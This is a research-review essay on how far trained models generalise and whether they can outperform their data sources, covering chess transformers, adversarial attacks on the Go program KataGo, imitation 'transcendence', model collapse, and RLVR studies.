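Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) examined this kind of failure in detail in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move, after deleting every position in which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions, which arise when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece, made up only 0.43% of the data. Deleting them put them outside the support of the training distribution. The transformer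 chose from nearly 2,000 possible moves, and nothing prevented it from choosing an illegal one.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles like those in training | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with a deleted type of position | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Games with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Games with two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
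| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The rules of movement carried over well to the unfamiliar puzzles, although nothing in the training loss required this. The only illegal thing the transformer did was move a piece that was shielding its own king from attack, a mistake it made in four of the 342 puzzles where it was possible.

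The transformer's judgement about which move is best carried over much less well. Part of the drop comes from the measure, since a starting position has many reasonable moves and a board full of knights may offer many ways to win. Complete games avoid this problem. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the transformer came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. Against people and programs on Lichess, however, it was about equally good at both. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on memorised openings and patterns, so the shuffled start handicaps both sides, while Stockfish searches the same way from any position.

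The transformer also played Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. About 96% of the transformer's moves were legal, but it came last. It won 76 of 250 games as Black, where checkmate is impossible, and 31 of 250 as White.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

Go provides the strongest evidence that skill learned through self-play can depend on the training distribution. Players place stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by a method similar to AlphaZero's and plays far better than any person. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began to attack it.

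Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network during its own search, but could not see or change the weights. It first won by making KataGo, playing without search, pass too early and lose on a scoring technicality. When the researchers blocked this, a new attacker found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

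This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search visited 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. With ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online without computer help.

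KataGo had the information it needed to avoid these losses. The rules determine whether each ring of stones can survive, and KataGo had the rules and could simulate any position. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power would have no such weakness. KataGo's network had learned a way of judging groups of stones that works in the games it plays against itself but fails on rings. More search helps, because simulated moves follow the rules even in unfamiliar positions, but the network still determines which moves the search examines.

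### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working. But after the attacker was trained further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against that attacker, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer and trained it from scratch by self-play until it reached the level of top professionals.

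| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with ring positions, to December 2023 | Lures KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
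| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits almost never won at 4,096, and each defended version was good at stopping the attacks it had trained against. One successful attack, which lured KataGo into giving away two stones, was of a new kind, but most of the others needed only a slightly different ring. The differences between the rings look subtle to people and hardly affect how to defend, and the defence is easy to explain to a beginner. KataGo's network learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

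A program found these worst cases by playing a huge number of games against a fixed opponent, so they do not show how KataGo would do in an unfamiliar position picked at random. The transformer's failure suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself seldom faces an opponent that builds such rings on purpose, so its games rarely produce the results that would correct the mistake. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, or against a much larger collection of attacks.

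## Whether a model of human text can exceed its authors

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ilya Sutskever argued against the view that a language model can at best write as well as the people whose text it learned from. Many people conclude this because a model in basic training has only human text to learn from, whereas AlphaZero could surpass human players because it could check its play against the rules of the game. Sutskever granted that the view looks right on the surface, since a network that learns to predict what people do would seem able only to copy them.

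The conclusion does not account for two differences between a model and the people it learns from. People usually know what they are going to say before they write it, while a model must predict each token from the earlier ones, which may take skills that the writers never used. The software that picks tokens from the model's probabilities can also reproduce the writers' mistakes less often than they made them.

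### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever imagines the last page of a detective novel, where the detective has gathered everyone and is about to name the culprit. To predict the name, a model has to work out from the clues who did it. Finzi and colleagues point out that the novelist may never have made that deduction, because a novelist can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards.

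With six equally likely suspects, a model that ignores the clues has a loss of 2.58 bits on the culprit's name, and one that solves the mystery has almost none. This difference is a tiny part of the loss on a whole novel, so training will favour deduction only if the same skill also helps with a great many other texts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, gives a more extreme example in *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators*. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. Computing the hash is quick, but if the function is good, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the hash. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. Whoever made the list started with the texts, but a model reading from left to right has to predict each text from its hash.

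If the texts are random four-digit PINs, a model could in principle hash all 10,000 possibilities and pick the one whose hash matches, which would save 13.3 bits per entry. Random passwords of 20 lower-case letters have about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, too many to try. A perfect-fit model would by definition get these passwords right too, so no real transformer will ever fit such text perfectly.

Yudkowsky's other examples are more ordinary. The model has to predict the results section of a scientific paper without running the experiment. Writers may spend days on a page that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Even human error can be hard to predict. Knowing both the right answer and that a particular pupil forgets to carry makes it easier to predict that the pupil will write 52 for 27 + 35.

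Yudkowsky concludes that models like GPT train on a harder task than being a human. Several readers objected that we can infer little about what a network will learn from the difficulty of its training task. One saw no reason to think that existing architectures could ever predict so well, given realistic limits on size and data. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering only the narrower claim that training on human text cannot produce abilities beyond those of humans. He is right on that point, because the loss can keep falling after a model reaches human level, although nothing guarantees that it will.

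Another comment quotes the pseudonymous writer janus, who argues that the limit on what a model can learn from a dataset is the structure that all the examples imply together, not the ability of the most capable person in it. This agrees with the data processing inequality, which allows a model trained on three unreliable witnesses to be more reliable than any of them.

### Skills that the source never used

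Finzi and colleagues based an experiment on the detective story. A program picks 32 random bits and applies rule 30, the cellular automaton that scrambles its input, for four steps. It then deletes the first h of the original bits and prints the rest, followed by the final row. This is easy for the program whatever h is, but a transformer has to predict the final row without the deleted bits.

Suppose two bits are missing, and each of the four possibilities (00, 01, 10 and 11) leads to a different final row. If the first cell of the final row is 1 in three of the four cases, the best prediction is a 1 with probability 3/4. If the cell is 1, three possibilities remain, and later cells rule out two of them. After that, rule 30 determines the rest of the row. The total loss is 2 bits, the same as the number of missing bits.

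The transformers' loss did converge to h bits. But the computation this took grew exponentially with h, which fits a strategy of running all 2^h possibilities through the rule and eliminating those that do not match. There are 8 possibilities for three missing bits and about a million for 20. This growth is only indirect evidence that the networks used that strategy, but any successful method had to infer something about the missing bits, which the program that generated the data never did.

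Finzi and colleagues also tried a problem in which a model can estimate the missing information with little computation. The problem used Markov chains, which are processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. For each example, a program created a random chain with eight possible symbols, stored as a table in which each symbol's row gives the probabilities of what comes next. The program used the full table to generate a sequence of 512 symbols, then printed the table with h rows missing, followed by the sequence.

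If the current symbol's row is in the printed table, the model can look up the probabilities. If the row is missing, it has to estimate them from the sequence so far. For example, if A followed C 12 of the 20 times C appeared, the probability that A follows C is roughly 60%. The transformer first learned to use the table and later learned to estimate missing rows. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for a model that does both. Epiplexity, the measure of how much structure the model absorbed, was higher when only some rows were missing than when all or none were, because the model needed both methods only in that case.

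The program that generated the data always had the full table, so it never estimated a probability from examples. The transformer learned to do so just by predicting the program's output, which refutes the claim that a model can learn only the procedures that produced its data. The skill is modest, since any statistician could do the same, but in other cases predicting data could require much more than generating it. Finzi and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor's program can be than the program that generated the data.

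The gap depends on limited computing power. With unlimited time, a short program can predict the data by trying every possible hidden value and running the generating program on each. A learner with limited time needs cleverer methods, which take more code.

### When the rule is too slow to run

A learner may also lack the time to run the rule that generated its data. In Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a rule of a few lines. Small patterns called gliders emerge, travel across the grid and collide with other patterns. A learner with enough time can predict the grid by applying the rule repeatedly. If that would take too long, it would do better to learn which patterns exist, how fast they move and what happens when they collide, even though these facts take far longer to describe than the rule.

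Finzi and colleagues looked for this effect with rule 54, whose patterns also travel and collide. One transformer predicted the final row directly, and another worked through the rows in between. At small computing budgets, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity grew as the budget increased. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly overtook it, and epiplexity dropped sharply. The step-by-step model had probably learned the simple rule and no longer needed a catalogue of patterns.

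This is evidence that a learner with limited computing power can absorb more structure than the rule contains, but it measures only how much the networks learned and doesn't show what they learned. Finzi and colleagues regard the sudden drop as unusual, and expect that more computing power will usually reveal more structure in natural data.

Human writing is probably closer to the case in which nobody can run the rule. A model can't simulate an author's brain, so it has to predict the author's words from regularities in how people think and write. Some of these may be ones that no author has noticed, because no author has read millions of others.

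### A chess model that outplays its teachers

A model can also outperform its sources without having any skill they lack. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word for a model that outperforms everyone who produced its data. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers on game records from the chess website Lichess, using only games between players below a certain rating. The models predicted the records one character at a time, without seeing a board or being given the rules.

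The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely outputs. In the usual definition, the software raises each output's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 almost always gives the most likely output.

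Suppose that 40% of players find the right move in a position, and three wrong moves attract 20% each. A model that fits these players perfectly is also right 40% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raises this to 57% at 0.5, 84% at 0.25 and 99.7% at 0.1. If the model takes the most likely move, it is always right. In effect, the players vote, and the right move wins because their mistakes are spread over several alternatives.

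Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model cannot achieve transcendence at a temperature of 1. If each of k players is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, the perfect-fit model f̂ is an average of the players f₁, …, fₖ. Its expected score R is therefore the average of theirs:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

An average cannot exceed the best of the values that go into it. At low temperature, the model's output is no longer an average of the players, so this limit does not apply. The model can then outperform the best player whenever the most popular moves score better than that player does.

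By choosing the most likely move, a model can outplay a single player it learned from if that player's mistakes are random. It can also outplay two specialists. Suppose one always finds the right move in openings and guesses at random among four moves in endgames, while the other does the reverse. With equal numbers of openings and endgames, each is right 62.5% of the time. A model trained equally on both gives the right move a probability of 62.5% in every position and each of the other three 12.5%, so its most likely move is always right.

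The experiments matched the theory in two of three cases. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's top choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder badly once, and different players blunder in different ways, so the majority vote at low temperature removes many of the blunders.

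Zhang and colleagues think the strongest group failed to produce transcendence because its moves were less varied. They compared how much players' moves varied in common positions and found the most variety among players rated up to 1000 and the least among those rated up to 1500. In their view, a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models. The comparison also left out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique, so the "vote" there must depend on the model treating different positions as similar.

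Learning from very strong players, however, does not make a model as strong as they are. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess transformer rated about 1,900 and versions of it specialised on the games of 14 individual players, including the grandmasters Wesley So and Hikaru Nakamura. All the specialised versions stayed within about 40 points of the original, while both grandmasters have been rated above 2,750. Ratings against programs are not directly comparable with ratings between people, but this does not explain so large a gap. Imitating a player's moves evidently did not reproduce the calculation behind them.

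### Combining what different people know

Economist Tom Cunningham had already made the argument about averaging in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), which lists removing noise as the first of five ways an imitator can beat people. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the chess work to factual knowledge in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented thousands of facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated expert some of them, and trained language models on text generated from the experts.

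When each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model's most likely answers were more than 80% accurate. About 20 experts agree on the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 disagree with one another. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to 20%, as Zhang and colleagues' theorem predicts.

Real people often share misconceptions, so a vote among them may give the wrong answer. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. In one experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model was nearly perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

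A model can exceed its authors even at a temperature of 1. Suppose a doctor is right about medicine 90% of the time and about law 50% of the time, and a lawyer is the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If the doctor writes 90% of the medical texts and the lawyer writes 90% of the legal ones, a perfect-fit model is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time in both subjects. That is no better than the texts in either subject, but it is better than either author's overall accuracy. The theorem about chess players does not rule this out, because it assumes that everyone contributes equally in every situation.

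Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer, because one expert knew the first necessary fact and another knew the second. The training data included 80,000 two-fact answers from experts who knew both parts. On the new combinations, a model answering directly was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing from common associations. Rephrasing the single facts in varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%. The model therefore outperformed every expert on these questions, but it still got many wrong even though the data contained all the necessary facts.

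Imitators can also outperform their teachers by working faster. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a network that has learned an expert's general method can handle far larger problems than the expert could in practice.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

A vote cannot correct a mistake when more voters make it than choose the right answer. Suppose 30% of players find the right move, 50% fall into the same trap and the rest choose various other moves. At a temperature of 1, a model that fits their play perfectly is right 30% of the time, but if it always takes the most likely move, it always falls into the trap. Low temperature therefore makes shared mistakes more frequent. If nearly all the texts on a subject repeat the same false belief, a perfect-fit model will repeat it too.

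Zhang and colleagues stress that they have shown the removal of errors, not new abstract reasoning, and Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills out of their classification. But removing errors can produce a result that none of the sources achieved. If every author gets each step of a 50-step argument right 90% of the time, one author would complete the whole argument correctly about once in 200 attempts. A model that takes the most popular step each time would always succeed if the authors' mistakes were independent, but it would fail if most authors got even one step wrong.

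Real models also make their own mistakes. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay credits the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the argument that these mistakes build up as a model writes. If a model analysing a chess game wrongly writes that the queen is gone, it may continue as if this were true. The argument does not apply to a perfect-fit model sampled at a temperature of 1, which matches its sources exactly, including their mistakes.

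For the same reason, such a model's stories and essays are no better on average than those it learned from, even if predicting them required great skill. To use that skill, someone has to give the model the right beginning, such as the clues of a mystery or a sequence from an unknown Markov chain. The model can then give an answer that the original author might not have found from the same information.

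On the podcast, Sutskever suggested a more ambitious prompt, asking the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and ability would do, even if no such person exists. He thought a good enough model could work this out from the behaviour of ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". But if nobody in the data has that ability, the model might extrapolate from the difference between average and excellent thinkers, or it might write what ordinary people imagine a genius would say. Both can fit the training text perfectly, so the outcome depends on the model's inductive bias, or on further training that rewards correct answers.

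## What reinforcement learning and self-generated data add

Once developers have used up the available human text, the easiest source of more training data is the model's own output. According to the conservation argument, training on this output should help little, because a model that only imitates itself can at best stay the same. Any improvement has to come from choosing among the outputs or from a check that adds information the model lacked.

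### Training on copies of copies

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that repeatedly training models on generated data makes them deteriorate and lose the tails (rare cases) of the original distribution, an effect called model collapse. Borji (2024), in *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)*, describes a feedback loop in which each model learns from the flawed output of earlier ones, so errors compound.

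The simplest example is a bell curve (a Gaussian) that someone keeps refitting to its own samples. Draw n numbers from a curve with variance σ², fit a new curve to their mean and variance, discard the numbers, draw n more from the new curve, and repeat. Numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average a little too small. After t rounds,

average variance = σ² (1 − 1/n)^t

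With 100 numbers per round, the average variance falls to 37% of the original after 100 rounds and to less than 1% after 500. (A standard correction keeps the average variance constant, but the variance in almost every run still shrinks towards zero.) The centre also drifts, and the curve ends up as a narrow spike, typically about as far from the true centre as a single random observation is.

Rare cases can vanish in one round of training. A word that appears in one text in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 texts. A model that fits only that sample gives the word zero probability, and no later generation can recover it. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, since each generation gets information about the original data only through the previous one.

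The result depends on discarding the earlier data. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse can be avoided when synthetic data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. The bell curve behaves the same way. If each round adds 100 new numbers to the pool and fits the next curve to the whole pool, the average variance never falls below 98% of the original.

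Researchers also disagree about what "model collapse" means, as the title *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) indicates. Shumailov and colleagues wrote about models losing the tails of the data distribution, while other researchers study a gradual decline in quality or diversity. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* argues that the collapse results are irrelevant to real language models, because developers never discard all their real data and train only on random outputs. People also select, correct and comment on the outputs they publish, which adds information.

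### Making good answers cheap to reach

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that training a model on its own output cannot give it information it lacks, but they explain why such training can still help. Models are often better at judging answers than at producing them, so a model can train towards the answers it rates most highly, which Huang and colleagues call "sharpening".

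In their main example, the rating is the probability the model gives the whole answer. This is easy to compute for any given answer, but finding the answer with the highest probability can be extremely hard. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, and after B, it gives one continuation a probability of 90%. Each answer that starts with A has a probability of 6%, while the best answer that starts with B has 36%. Software that picks the most likely token at each step starts with A, so it misses the most likely answer.

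One way to sharpen a model is to sample many answers to each question, keep the most probable one and fine-tune the model on the results. Another is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal outcome of the second method gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π(y)^(1 + 1/β)

where π(y) is its original probability and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.25, the exponent is 5, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 32 times as likely. This is the effect of low temperature in the chess transformers, applied to whole answers instead of single characters.

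Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks. Sampling 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often worked better than choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also improved the models they tried it on, so those models kept some of the benefit without repeated sampling. The researchers describe the gain as computational rather than statistical.

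Sharpening works only if the model's confidence goes together with correctness. Otherwise, like low temperature, it makes common mistakes more frequent.

### What a verifier adds

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, and gives the same wrong answer in 30 of the other 99. Sharpening would favour the wrong answer, and so would a vote among samples. A verifier, such as a program that runs proposed code against a set of tests, can pick out the right one. The chance of at least one success in k tries is

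1 − (1 − 0.01)^k

which is 63% for 100 tries and 99% for 500.

Each check returns yes or no, so it supplies at most one bit, and here it averages only 0.08 bits because the result is nearly always no. A yes supplies log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. For comparison, a person who picks the best of 1,024 outputs adds at most ten bits. Even these small amounts can save many attempts. If the model trains on the verified answer until it usually gives that answer, the next user needs one or two tries instead of about a hundred.

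The source of those bits depends on the verifier. A laboratory measurement brings in new information about the world, while a proof checker only adds computation.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) builds such checks into training. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, perhaps eight, and the verifier scores each one 1 or 0. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If one answer in eight is right, the push towards it is seven times as strong as the push away from each wrong answer. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, and with the standard method the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens 92% of the time for a model that succeeds once in 100 tries, and almost always for one that succeeds once in a billion.

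### Can the base model already do it?

RLVR may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may only make rare successes common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries.

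Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original "base" models with one try, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised first-try accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

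Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average first-try accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many tries. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other, so its average first-try accuracy has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

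Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the working behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and for 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, training on worked solutions from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve, as one would expect if the stronger model supplied new information.

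Later results point the same way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model solved only after training. The original model could solve each of them within 64 tries. According to the paper, though, longer training can still modestly improve reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changed which outputs a model produced but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

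*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that this pattern holds for a model that chooses among a fixed set of strategies, where each strategy is the only way to solve some problems. In this setting, every improvement in first-try accuracy lowers the success rate on some problems. Suppose 60% of problems need algebra, 40% need geometry, and the model picks each method half the time. If training makes it pick algebra 90% of the time, its overall success rate rises from 50% to 58%, but its success rate on geometry problems falls from 50% to 10%.

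The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes a fixed set of strategies, so the model cannot invent one. It also assumes that the model picks a strategy without looking at the problem, whereas a competent student uses geometry on geometry problems. Liu shows that the trade-off disappears if the model can adjust its choice separately for each problem. The theorem therefore explains how RLVR can narrow a model's abilities, but it cannot show that RLVR never extends them.

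### Gains hidden by losses

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

They blame most of the losses on training with problems that the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem in one of every eight tries will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256, so more practice on that problem cannot raise pass@256. But it can make the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average first-try accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

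Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight answers had failed, using a variant of the method that lowers the probability of wrong answers even when no right one is available. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Their result weakens the argument that a falling total means the model has gained no new abilities. But "unsolvable" here means only that 256 tries failed, and a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

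A transformer gives every sequence some probability, so no number of failed tries can prove that the base model could never produce a given solution. The practical question is whether training can make a solution common when the base model would not produce it in any realistic number of tries.

### Building procedures from familiar steps

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested this with a small transformer whose whole training history they controlled. It first learned to rewrite strings using simple rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter, and was rewarded only if that letter was correct. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would have exceeded the 256-token limit.

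The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 tries. It had learned to combine steps, for example replacing "bae" directly with "a". Fine-tuning only on successful attempts worked less well, because the model also copied invalid shortcuts that happened to appear in them. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it can discourage steps that are more common in the failures.

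The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. They tested it on four levels of problems that required shortcuts, with 40 problems at each level. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at the four levels within 16 tries, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also used a shortcut that no example had shown and no training problem had required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases.

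This is good evidence against the view that RLVR only reweights complete solutions the base model already produces. But the new procedures were still combinations of known steps, and the problems were hard mainly because of the token limit. The small transformer also did not reliably develop the useful shortcuts when its early training contained single reductions but few chains of them.

Other experiments differ on how much preparation a model needs before it can combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual operations on strings. After reinforcement learning, the model could apply these operations in sequence, including in longer sequences than it had practised, and the skill carried over to a different task. Next-token training on the same data had no such effect.

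In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning took a model from solving chains of two problems to solving chains of three to five, but only if fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains. Without them, the model made no progress, even though it had learned the individual skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on separate mathematical skills usually could not combine them, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a problem required a new strategy.

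Training directly on combinations seems more reliable. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. Compared with training on single problems, this raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than in training and unfamiliar arrangements of the calculation, though some arrangements remained much harder than others of the same depth.

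Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation that fits many of these results. They trained small models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, then applied reinforcement learning with problems of varying difficulty. Reinforcement learning improved first-try accuracy on problems of the original length, but not pass@128. Using it on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 percentage points. They call this range the model's "edge of competence".

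This also helps explain why Yue and colleagues saw no expansion, since their benchmarks covered familiar kinds of mathematics and code. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports large gains from prolonged training in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, including 54.8% on logic puzzles, but higher accuracy alone does not settle the dispute because both sides expect it. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, a related study, ProRL, found that prolonged training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling.

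### Four steps in training, eleven in testing

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, January 2026) proves that rewards for final answers can teach a transformer a general procedure. The transformer was given the links of two separate chains in scrambled order and a starting point on one of them. It had to name the last point on that chain, and could write down other points before answering.

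In one experiment, each chain had 12 points, and every training example started at most four steps from the end. The trained single-layer transformer solved every test example, including those that started eleven steps away. It followed the chain one link at a time, although the reward never depended on the route. This is easier than handling longer inputs, because the test inputs were no longer than those in training and each step was the same simple operation. But the model still took more steps than it ever had in training.

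The theorem behind this result, which covers a simplified transformer, requires enough training examples that start close to the end. At first the model moves almost at random, stepping forward only slightly more often than not. If it starts near the end, this slight bias often takes it straight to the right answer, so the reward strengthens the bias. If it starts far away, it will almost certainly jump between the chains before it finishes and is then equally likely to end on either one, so a small improvement in its steps hardly changes the reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that, without any easier examples, the model barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chains.

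They found a similar pattern when they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve systems of equations. The table shows its accuracy on problems of difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mix from 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Even mix from 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did far better on the test after training only on easier problems than after training only on problems like those in the test. Training only on very easy problems also failed, so the training problems needed to cover a range of difficulty.

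### Self-play for language models

Training still requires problems of suitable difficulty. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single language model proposes short programming tasks and then tries to solve them, while ordinary software runs the code to establish what it does. Depending on the task, the model must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs. The software rejects proposed programs that fail to run, are unsafe or give different results each time.

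Running the code gives answers that the model may not be able to work out itself. If the model proposes a program that doubles each number in a list and then sorts them, it does not need to know the result for 3, 1, 2, because running the program returns 2, 4, 6. The "zero" means that this stage of training uses no human-made tasks. Unlike AlphaZero, the model had already learned from human text.

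In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) ask when such a loop can keep improving. They point out that, unlike in chess self-play, the two roles are not opponents in a zero-sum game. They see the loop as a model generating its own training data, and use epiplexity to describe how much a learner can absorb from that data.

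On this account, learning relies on the fact that posing a problem or checking an answer can be much easier than solving the problem. A weak proposer and a weak checker can therefore train a stronger solver. For improvement to continue, training must also turn the stronger solver into a better proposer and checker. Otherwise the model will improve mainly at tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming.

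Task difficulty also matters. Some systems reward the proposer for tasks that the solver gets right about half the time. At a 50% success rate, each check supplies one bit of information, compared with 0.08 bits at 1%. Liu, Qi and colleagues explain this target in terms of the model's capacity, because a task that is too easy contains nothing new to learn and one that is too hard looks like noise. They conclude that the model needs more computing power as it improves, through a larger network or more time per answer. They measured the amount of learnable information on the three kinds of programming task and found that it varied substantially between rounds.

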